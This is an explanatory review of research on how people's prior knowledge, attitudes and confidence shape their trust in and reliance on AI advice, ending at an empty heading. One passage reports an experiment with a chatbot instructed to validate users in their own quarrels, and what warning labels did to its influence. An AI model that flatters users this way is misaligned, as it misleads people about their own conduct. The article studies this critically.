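# How prior knowledge and prior attitudes affect trust in AI-generated information

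## What prior knowledge, prior attitude and trust mean, and how their effects are measured

People who ask an AI system such as ChatGPT a question often already know something about the topic or have an opinion on it. Whether they trust the answer therefore depends on this knowledge and opinion as well as on the text. Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science study these effects mostly through experiments in which they give many people the same AI answer and record who believes it, acts on it or ignores it.

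Prior knowledge is what a person knows about a topic before seeing the AI's text. Prior attitude is how favourably or unfavourably they already view the topic or a position on it, and attitude towards AI is their general trust in or dislike of AI systems. Suppose a nurse and a shop assistant both ask a chatbot whether hospitals should require their staff to have a flu vaccination, and both get the same answer in favour. Only the nurse knows roughly how well the vaccine works. The nurse may also resent compulsory vaccination, while the shop assistant, whose mother is in hospital, supports it. Either of them may dislike chatbots in general. Knowledge and the two kinds of attitude can occur in any combination, so a study that records only knowledge may attribute an effect of attitude to knowledge.

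### Measuring what people know and favour

The crudest measure of knowledge is a job title. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies with clinicians, included 34 that examined expertise, typically separating experts from non-experts by years of experience or level of training. A test measures knowledge more directly, but many studies instead ask participants to rate their own familiarity with the subject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on judging used-car listings with AI advice, used one question that asked participants to rate their familiarity with assessing used-car prices from 1 to 5. Confidence is narrower still, because participants can rate it for a single answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students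 answer 30 reasoning questions and mark their confidence in each answer on a slider from 0% to 100%.

People's ratings of their own ability are only weakly related to their actual performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* combined 22 meta-analyses comparing the two and found an average correlation of .29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore account for about 8% of the variation in performance. The relation was stronger when people rated a specific skill. In *ExPerT* (2026), for example, self-described novices in chemistry averaged 5.1 out of 9 on a quiz, while people who called themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3. Self-ratings can thus separate groups fairly well and still be a poor guide to any one person's performance.

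Confidence also has effects separate from those of knowledge. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system than other participants did, and ended up less accurate. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) argue from earlier research that feeling competent is the main reason experts resist advice. They also warn that the "experts" in their own personal finance experiment need not have any credentials. The "experts" in a study may therefore be people who know a lot or people who think they do.

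Attitudes are easier to measure than knowledge, since there is no right answer to compare them with. Researchers usually ask people to rate their support for a policy, or their belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Just the Facts* (2026) measured attitude towards AI by asking participants how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with one statement, "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT." Such general attitudes affect what people expect of an AI before they have seen any of its output. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be before they got any feedback on it, and found that each step up on a measure of trust in automation went with an expected accuracy about 8 percentage points higher.

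### Trust, reliance and belief change

Trust is a person's stated or felt willingness to depend on a source or a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) treat trust as an attitude and distinguish it from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. To measure trust, they asked readers with machine-learning expertise to rate several statements about a research summary, including "Based on the abstract, I trust the research."

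Reliance means acting on advice or adopting it, whether or not a person says they trust it. A person can have either trust or reliance without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and that someone else may trust a system highly, without checking its advice, because it agrees with them. In studies that measure both, trust and reliance tend to be modestly related. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence predicted people's decisions after a conversation with it (standardised coefficient .21), but less strongly than the position they had taken before the conversation (.48).

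Belief change is the difference between a person's ratings of a claim before and after reading the AI's text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans rate their support for one of four policies, such as paying college athletes, before and after reading an AI-written argument for it. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views so that the messages could change people's minds, and one should not expect shifts of that size on abortion or gun control.

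A person can distrust a text and still be influenced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust, but it had no reliable effect on how right participants thought they were or on their willingness to apologise and make amends.

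That result is less clear than the title suggests. Trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations and participants' sense of being right fell by 0.08, almost as much, but only the first drop was statistically significant. A label that lowers trust so little cannot show much about the effect of a serious loss of trust. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) give a more striking example in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In their first experiment, participants were warned that a video was fake, then watched it show a local official confessing to a bribe. They still rated his guilt at 0.87 on a scale from −3 to +3, against −0.40 among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise. The video influenced even people who believed the warning. The official was fictional, though, and some participants may have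 taken the video as part of the story they were meant to judge.

This might happen because an argument can be good whoever makes it. The nurse may have a low opinion of chatbots and still find that a statistic in the answer fits what she has seen on the ward. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may also work by making people feel understood, which their banners did not change. Trust is still relevant. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning cut the change in people's attitudes and beliefs by about 46% across two experiments, a large reduction that still left more than half of the change.

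### Weight of advice

When the question has a numerical answer, researchers can measure reliance more finely. They have the person make a first estimate, show the advice, and take a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the shop assistant guesses that 40% of hospital staff have a flu vaccination each year. The chatbot says 60%, and he settles on 50%. His weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it. The first estimate is needed because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final answer close to the advice may come from someone who moved a long way towards it or from someone who was already there.

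The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If the shop assistant had started at 59 and ended at 62, his weight would be 3. The weight falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models the weight of advice using r, which is how precise a person thinks the advice is relative to their own first estimate. If they average the two, weighting each by how precise they think it is, the weight of advice is r / (1 + r). Someone who thinks the chatbot is as precise as they are has r = 1 and gives it a weight of 0.5, while someone who thinks it is a third as precise gives it 0.25. Because r is a ratio, a weight of 0.25 from the nurse could mean either that she thinks poorly of chatbots or that she thinks well of herself.

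### Two opposite expectations about knowledge

Researchers also cannot tell from the weight of advice alone whether following the advice was wise, because they need to know whether the advice was right. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it is higher for a source that is right than for one that is wrong.

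One view is that knowledge should improve calibration, because people who know the subject can catch errors. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), an experiment with an image classifier, partly supports this. Knowledgeable users who first saw the system get things right later adjusted their trust to its performance, but those who saw its errors first formed a bad impression that lowered their trust from then on. The opposite view is that knowledge mainly makes people dismissive, so they reject good advice along with bad. Wolczynski and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that experts tend to under-rely and novices to over-rely. In the review of clinicians, experts thought the AI less helpful or trusted it less in four of the five studies that measured attitudes, but the studies of clinicians' behaviour gave mixed results.

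In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor had praised a student well, with advice from the language model GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. When the advice was wrong, lay people followed it on 75.5% of items and tutors on 66.0%. But the tutors also overrode correct advice more often, and since most of the advice was correct, their overall accuracy was lower. Without any AI, the tutors scored 69.6% and the lay people 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and both groups had taken the same short training beforehand. The tutors therefore had no visible advantage in knowledge on this task, so their resistance to the AI looks more like confidence than knowledge.

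An answer is congruent if it agrees with what the reader already believes or favours, and incongruent if it does not. People may reject an incongruent answer through motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. They may also lower their estimate of source reliability, the probability that the source reports the truth.

### Moderation

A moderator is a variable that makes the effect of something else larger or smaller. If an AI text persuades people who know little about its topic more than it persuades people who know a lot, knowledge moderates the text's effect. Researchers usually test for this with a regression equation:

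Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·K + b3·T·K

Y is the outcome, for instance belief change in points. T is 1 for people who read the AI text and 0 for people who did not. K is knowledge, say a quiz score from 0 to 10. For someone who did not read the text, the terms with T vanish and the equation predicts b0 + b2·K. For someone who did, it predicts b0 + b1 + b2·K + b3·K. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of the text:

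effect of the text = b1 + b3·K

Take invented values: b0 = 1, b1 = 12, b2 = 0.1 and b3 = −1.

| Quiz score K | Change without the text | Change with the text | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2 |

Each extra quiz point reduces the effect by one point. The coefficient b3, called the interaction, measures how much persuasion depends on knowledge. The coefficient b2 describes only how knowledgeable and ignorant people differ when neither has read anything.

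b1 is the effect of the text on someone whose K is zero, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers can easily mistake it for the average effect. To avoid this problem, researchers often subtract the average score from everyone's K, as *Just the Facts* did with its question about trust in AI. If the average quiz score in the example were 5, b1 would be 7 after this subtraction.

Prior attitude can replace K, but this adds a measurement problem. If someone already supports a policy at 95 out of 100, their score can increase by only five points, so a weak effect on strong supporters may simply reflect the upper limit of the scale.

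### Measured and randomised moderators

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign who reads the AI text, so people who read it and people who don't are alike on average, and any difference between the groups comes from the text. Researchers don't assign prior knowledge, such as a nurse's, this way. They measure what people already know, which is related to age, schooling, income and much else. Chen and colleagues' tutors, for example, were 22 years old on average and their lay people 39. If young people are warier of AI advice, or click through online tasks more carelessly, the same gap between tutors and lay people would appear even if expertise had no effect.

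Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, separates two claims that people often run together. One is that the effect differs between groups, which a randomised text and a measured moderator can establish. The other is that the moderator causes the difference, so that changing it would change the effect. Write Y(t, k) for a person's outcome with the text (t = 1) or without it (t = 0), and with knowledge (k = 1) or without it (k = 0). The causal claim concerns the average of

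{Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)} − {Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)}

which is the text's effect on people if they had the knowledge, minus its effect on the same people if they lacked it. Nobody ever observes more than one of these four outcomes for any person. Bansak's remedy is to estimate the effect of the moderator separately among people who got the treatment and people who did not, adjusting for background differences in each group, and then to take the difference. It works only if the researchers have measured every background difference that counts, which is a lot to ask.

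Experimenters can sometimes provide the knowledge themselves. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), non-experts invested in a simulated lending market with help from an AI assistant, and the experimenters gave only some of them access to knowledge drawn from expert decision-makers. Those participants trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong, though they invested no better overall. Providing knowledge this way gives much stronger evidence that it causes caution than measuring what participants already know. However, a briefing provides far less knowledge than ten years of work on a hospital ward. Firm attitudes are even harder to assign, because experimenters can't make a randomly chosen half of the participants oppose the death penalty.

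### Why interactions need so many people

Even as a plain description, an interaction is hard to estimate precisely. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, derives the number in its title. With N people split evenly between text and no text, and a standard deviation of σ in individual answers, the average effect has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 2σ/√N. Estimating the interaction means splitting each half again into knowledgeable and ignorant readers and comparing two differences, each noisier than the original. The standard error doubles to 4σ/√N.

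With 400 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2 points for the text's average effect and 4 points for the difference in effect between knowledgeable and ignorant readers. If the true average effect is 5.6 points, the experiment has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which is the usual target. If the effect also differs between the two groups by half as much, 2.8 points, the chance of detecting that difference is about 10%, and the experiments that do detect it will overstate it more than threefold on average. Raising the chance to 80% would take 6,400 people. That number depends heavily on the assumption that the difference is half the size of the average effect. If the text had the same average effect but moved only the ignorant readers, 400 people would be enough.

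Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an experiment needs 100 people to find an effect, showing that a moderator shrinks that effect by 70% requires 800. The blog also describes the common mistake of concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one but not the other. The two estimates may be nearly the same, with one just above the significance threshold and the other just below.

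Null results need the same caution. Gallegos and colleagues told some readers that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had. They planned their sample for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in persuasion between those labels. They found no sign that prior knowledge of the policy changed the label's effect, but by the arithmetic above, they had roughly a one in ten chance of detecting an interaction of 1.5 points.

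## Professional forecasters and lay people offered an algorithm's estimate

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether experts accept a machine's advice, which was then usually a single number. Two findings from that period seem to conflict. One is algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found appreciation among lay people but not among professional forecasters, who made little use of advice from algorithms or people.

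### One number with two labels

In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that 163 was the average guess of participants in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. The man weighed 164 pounds, so everyone would have done well to adopt the advice. On average, people moved 30% of the way towards it if they thought it came from people and 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm. Other tasks gave similar results:

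| Task | Weight of "human" advice | Weight of "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how a stranger would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing the man's weight, university sample | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating task. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would favour the human advice.

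People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. In Experiment 3, 403 people had to rank a US state by its number of airline passengers, and they chose beforehand whose estimate would determine their bonus. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Both groups had almost the same confidence in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore reflect high confidence in one's own judgement.

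The humans in these comparisons were other lay people. Logg's earlier working paper, *Theory of Machine* (2017), found that participants preferred a human expert to an algorithm whatever the subject. According to National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), a later meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and colleagues attributes such differences to how capable people think the AI is and whether they feel the decision calls for personal treatment.

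### The national security professionals

For Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the US government, and 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The researchers expected the professionals to feel like experts only on the sanctions and Brexit questions.

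The advice on the three events came from a public forecasting tournament. Some participants read that it was an algorithm's estimate, and others read that it was the average estimate of the tournament's forecasters.

The professionals gave advice much less weight than the lay people did (a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations) and less than the 30% typical of research on advice. Lay people again favoured the algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted both sources, so their resistance was to advice in general. They may still have slightly preferred one source, but only 61 of them answered all four questions, about 30 for each label, which is too few to detect a small difference.

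It is less clear that knowledge caused the resistance. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the lay people (3.7 against 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7), but people who forecast often aren't necessarily good at it. All but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were on average seven years older than the lay people. The statistical comparison also pools all four questions, including the man's weight. A career in national security doesn't help with that question, so ignoring advice on it reflects confidence or habit more than knowledge.

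### Why knowledge lowers the use of advice

Research on advice from people had already found this pattern with a better measure of knowledge. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) had 30 students estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's estimate of each date and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The half whose first estimates had smaller errors, whom Yaniv counted as more knowledgeable, gave the advice an average weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33. Equal weighting would be 0.5, so both groups favored their own estimates. Such discounting is a standard finding in the research that Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed in *Advice taking and decision-making*.

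Yaniv's explanation, which *Advice Taking in Decision Making* had proposed earlier, is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but cannot see the advisor's. People who know more can recall more reasons, so even if they aren't vain, their own estimate looks stronger to them than a number given without reasons.

Overconfidence can have the same effect without any extra knowledge. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 206 people forecast how well business students would do, then choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer, and others faced stricter rules. People under the lenient rule rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for the others. Both groups were about equally confident in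 the model, but those under the lenient rule chose it less often. Because the researchers assigned the rules at random, this is better evidence that confidence matters than a comparison of professionals with lay people.

Knowledge also varies from one question to the next for the same person. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. In the first, participants gave advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. Differences in age or schooling cannot explain this, because the same people judged both kinds of photograph. Their preference for advice labelled as an algorithm's also grew on hard photographs, but only by about 0.04. People whose first guesses were more accurate favoured the algorithm over other people's advice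 as much as others did.

People also tend to give less weight to advice that is far from their first estimate, especially when they know the subject. In Yaniv's second study, with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimate and only 0.17 to advice far from it. The other half showed no such decline, with weights between 0.44 and 0.53 at every distance. Discounting distant advice is reasonable up to a point. Someone who remembers that the Suez Canal opened in the 1860s should ignore an advisor who says 1830, while someone with no idea has little reason to reject any date.

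In a third study, Yaniv generated advice that pointed either towards the right answer or away from it. Both groups gave more weight to the helpful advice. The knowledgeable students' knowledge made them more cautious, but not reliably better at telling the two kinds of advice apart.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, corrected one part of this account by finding in six experiments that people gave little weight to very close advice as well as very distant advice. This was mainly because people often saw no need to change an estimate when the advice was close to it. Close advice still made them more confident, so a weight of 0 can mean either that someone dismissed the advice or that it reassured them.

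### Whether the discounting was a mistake

People whose own estimates are much better than the advice should give it little weight. Yaniv's first study reports enough to check this roughly with the formula r / (1 + r), where r is the precision of the advice relative to the first estimate. Precision falls with the square of the typical error. The advisors were wrong by 49.6 years on average and the knowledgeable students by 46.3, so for them:

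r = (46.3 / 49.6)² = 0.87, and the best weight is 0.87 / 1.87 = 0.47

For the less knowledgeable students, who were wrong by 66.0 years, r is 1.77 and the best weight on the advice is 0.64. The calculation assumes that students' and advisors' errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. If that is roughly right, the knowledgeable students had good reason to give the advice less weight than the others did, but their weight of 0.20 was still too low. The less knowledgeable students, who gave it a weight of 0.33, were at least as far from their ideal. Yaniv's own calculation, which uses the correct answers, gives a lower average ideal weight of 0.44, still above the actual average of 0.27.

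The knowledgeable students' stubbornness did little harm to their accuracy. Moving a fifth of the way towards the advice cut their average error from 46.3 to 38.9 years. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight they gave the advice would have cut it only to 37.8, so most of the benefit came from using a second opinion at all.

Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice hurt the national security professionals' accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but lay people were more accurate when it was labeled as an algorithm's.

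That conclusion depends on three events, and the advice did badly on one of them:

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric cars | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyberattack | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| UK begins leaving the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice's average score is 0.68. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50, so the advice was less accurate on these events than a constant 50%. Luck also played a large part. The sanctions came on 29 December, two days before the deadline, and Tesla missed the target by 3,770 cars. If Tesla had delivered 5% more cars, the advice on Tesla would have scored 1.28, and ignoring it would have looked wise. The comparison also uses final forecasts, so it does not show how good the professionals' first estimates were.

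Three events are too few to show that these professionals were biased, but there are general reasons to think they should have listened to the advice. An average of many people's forecasts usually beats any one person's, so over hundreds of questions the professionals would probably have done better by listening. Dietvorst and colleagues also mention a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more expertise relied less on an algorithm and did worse.

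Lay people also gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as coming from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice as based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the one person's advice a weight of 0.24, when the ideal is about 0.5, and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, when the ideal for an average of 314 estimates is close to 1. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person but fell further short of the ideal with it.

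*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, notes that much of the research evaluates reliance on algorithms against a known outcome. In many professional decisions the right answer is never known, so accuracy cannot show whether an expert who overrides an algorithm is biased.

### Dropping an algorithm after it errs

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants forecast business students' success or states' airline traffic, and chose whether a bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some of them could judge the model's accuracy because they saw a series of its forecasts alongside the correct answers.

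People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even though it was more accurate. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model on the students and 90–97% more on the airlines. Participants who saw both the human's record and the model's were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing a human's mistakes did not make people abandon the human in the same way.

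Appreciation and aversion are therefore compatible. People tend to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply once they see mistakes. Knowledge may speed this up, because someone who knows the subject can recognise a mistake without being told the answer. In the image-classifier experiment described earlier, knowledgeable users were the ones whose trust stayed lower after early errors. An expert could therefore give up on a system that a novice keeps using, which is wise only if the expert does better alone.

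### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

In all these experiments the advice was a number with little or no explanation. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it, they should discount a chatbot's advice less, since a chatbot gives reasons. But a knowledgeable reader can also find fault with those reasons. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that conversation could improve calibration by revealing how competent the advisor is, or harm it through rhetoric. People may also like a chatbot's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but their donations were no different from those of people who got human advice or none.

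Wolczynski and colleagues tested advice that came with an explanation. Their 455 participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about personal finance, each with two good answers. Participants chose an answer, then could switch after seeing an AI's recommendation and the reasons for it. One group got advice on every question. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen questions. On the last two questions, both groups got sound advice to choose a different option, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. They classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest as perceived experts.

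| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI always gave advice, perceived experts accepted its recommendations about half as often as other people, so seeing its reasons did not remove their resistance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for whether people's first choice was a good one. Rejecting the advice was not always a mistake, because anyone who had already picked one good answer gained nothing by switching to the other good one.

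Perceived experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes declined to give it. Everyone else accepted slightly less, which could be chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, and the researchers had registered that prediction in advance. Sometimes declining to advise seems to have kept perceived experts' acceptance from falling. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, and went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes declined. These figures come from only 182 answers.

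Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to reconcile each recommendation with their own view. Perceived experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point increase. The group that always received advice may also have become annoyed. On two of the middle questions, their AI recommended the other good answer even to people who had already chosen a good one, while the other AI stayed silent. The researchers found no sign that perceived experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they had few people to test this on.

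They also replaced self-rated skill with the accuracy of people's first answers and found that accuracy did not change the effect of the silences. They conclude that people's perceived competence matters, rather than their actual competence. But each person answered only eight questions, so accuracy is a noisy measure of competence, and that noise could hide a real effect.

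## Dermatologists shown an AI answer with its sources

The perceived experts in the personal finance experiment were people who rated their own skill highly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) instead tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered questions with known answers, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it had used, and answered again. Unlike the professional forecasters, who had discounted a number shown on its own, these physicians could check the advice against its sources.

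### Answering alone, then with the AI

Three of the physicians were still in specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after completing it. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from public collections of medical test questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

The researchers built the AI system, CORA. It searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook for relevant passages and gives them to a language model (Llama 4 Scout in this experiment), which uses them to answer the question and lists the passages it used. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer and its citations, and the physician marked whether each cited passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, the physician kept the first answer or changed it. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook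 so that reputation would not affect the ratings, and they never told the physicians whether CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%:

| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

After seeing CORA's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong decisions and changed 23 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 87 correct decisions, or 11.8 percentage points in accuracy. Accuracy improved for 37 of the physicians and fell for one. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain could come from reconsidering alone. That share was probably small, because in the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on reconsidering, though CORA's mistake may have distracted them.

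### Two rates of appropriate reliance

A rise in average accuracy does not show whether the physicians could tell good advice from bad. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates to measure this ability. Both exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases.

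relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who always follows the AI's answer scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. To score high on both, a person has to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

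The physicians' first answer was wrong in 215 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of them. They switched to its answer in 110:

relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

Their first answer was right in 521 decisions, and CORA was wrong in 48 of those. They kept their answer in 31:

relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. In 17 of these cases, they had seen a wrong answer from CORA. The other six are odd because CORA had agreed with the physician. Perhaps its citations looked so weak that they raised doubts, or someone clicked carelessly.

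Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. In an extreme case, AI reliance would be near 100% and self-reliance near zero. These physicians were far from that extreme. They followed correct advice in 64% of the cases where they needed it and wrong advice in 35% of the cases where it could mislead them.

The physicians would still have done better by following CORA every time, because it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Using their own judgement, they kept 31 right answers when CORA was wrong, but they also rejected 61 corrections. They therefore fell short of what Schemmer and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", which requires people with AI help to be more accurate than both the AI and themselves unaided. Chanda and colleagues regard giving up a right answer as more dangerous than rejecting a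 correction, but a wrong diagnosis is no better for the patient when the doctor reached it alone, and giving up a right answer was also much less common here.

Lay people in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment had very different rates. One hundred of them received plain AI advice while judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their AI reliance was 29.6% and their self-reliance was 71.9%. The AI was right about only half of the reviews, so ignoring it did little harm, and the difference in rates does not show that dermatologists are more open-minded than the public. Raees and Papangelis also point out that little research has examined whether such rates are valid across different fields.

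Another group in the hotel experiment saw which words had led the AI to its verdict. Their AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, and their self-reliance was about the same, at 69.5%. Showing the AI's reasons seems to have made its right advice more persuasive, but not its wrong advice. The dermatologists seemed to respond less well to citations.

### Citations as a cue

Chanda and colleagues split both rates by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer:

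| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support were more willing to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong. When they saw none, they almost never gave up a correct answer, but they also ignored two-thirds of CORA's corrections.

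A citation can seem to support an answer when it doesn't. For example, a passage may cover the right disease and the right drug but not show that the drug suits the patient described in the question. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often missed this difference.

Relying on citations was still a sensible rule. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of them saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% of the rest. The table shows a similar pattern in the disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support for its answer. By trusting apparent support, the physicians gained 93 right answers and lost 15. But they had little else to help them identify the 23 cases in which CORA was wrong. A better language model would make fewer errors, but the remaining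 errors would still come with citations.

The figures for wrong advice are based on 23 and 25 decisions, so one decision changes each figure by about four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for self-reliance run from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

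A bigger problem is that the physicians judged the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who had only guessed might find that answer convincing and therefore both rate its citations as supportive and switch to it, whereas one who was sure of the right answer would do neither. The researchers told physicians to rate support separately from whether they believed the answer, but that is hard. The ratings may therefore partly measure how convinced each physician already was, so the drop from 92% to 35% cannot be attributed to the citations.

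To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign each answer good passages, irrelevant ones or none. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, raised people's trust in a language model's answers. But the participants were not experts, and the experiment measured stated trust rather than decisions.

### Years of experience

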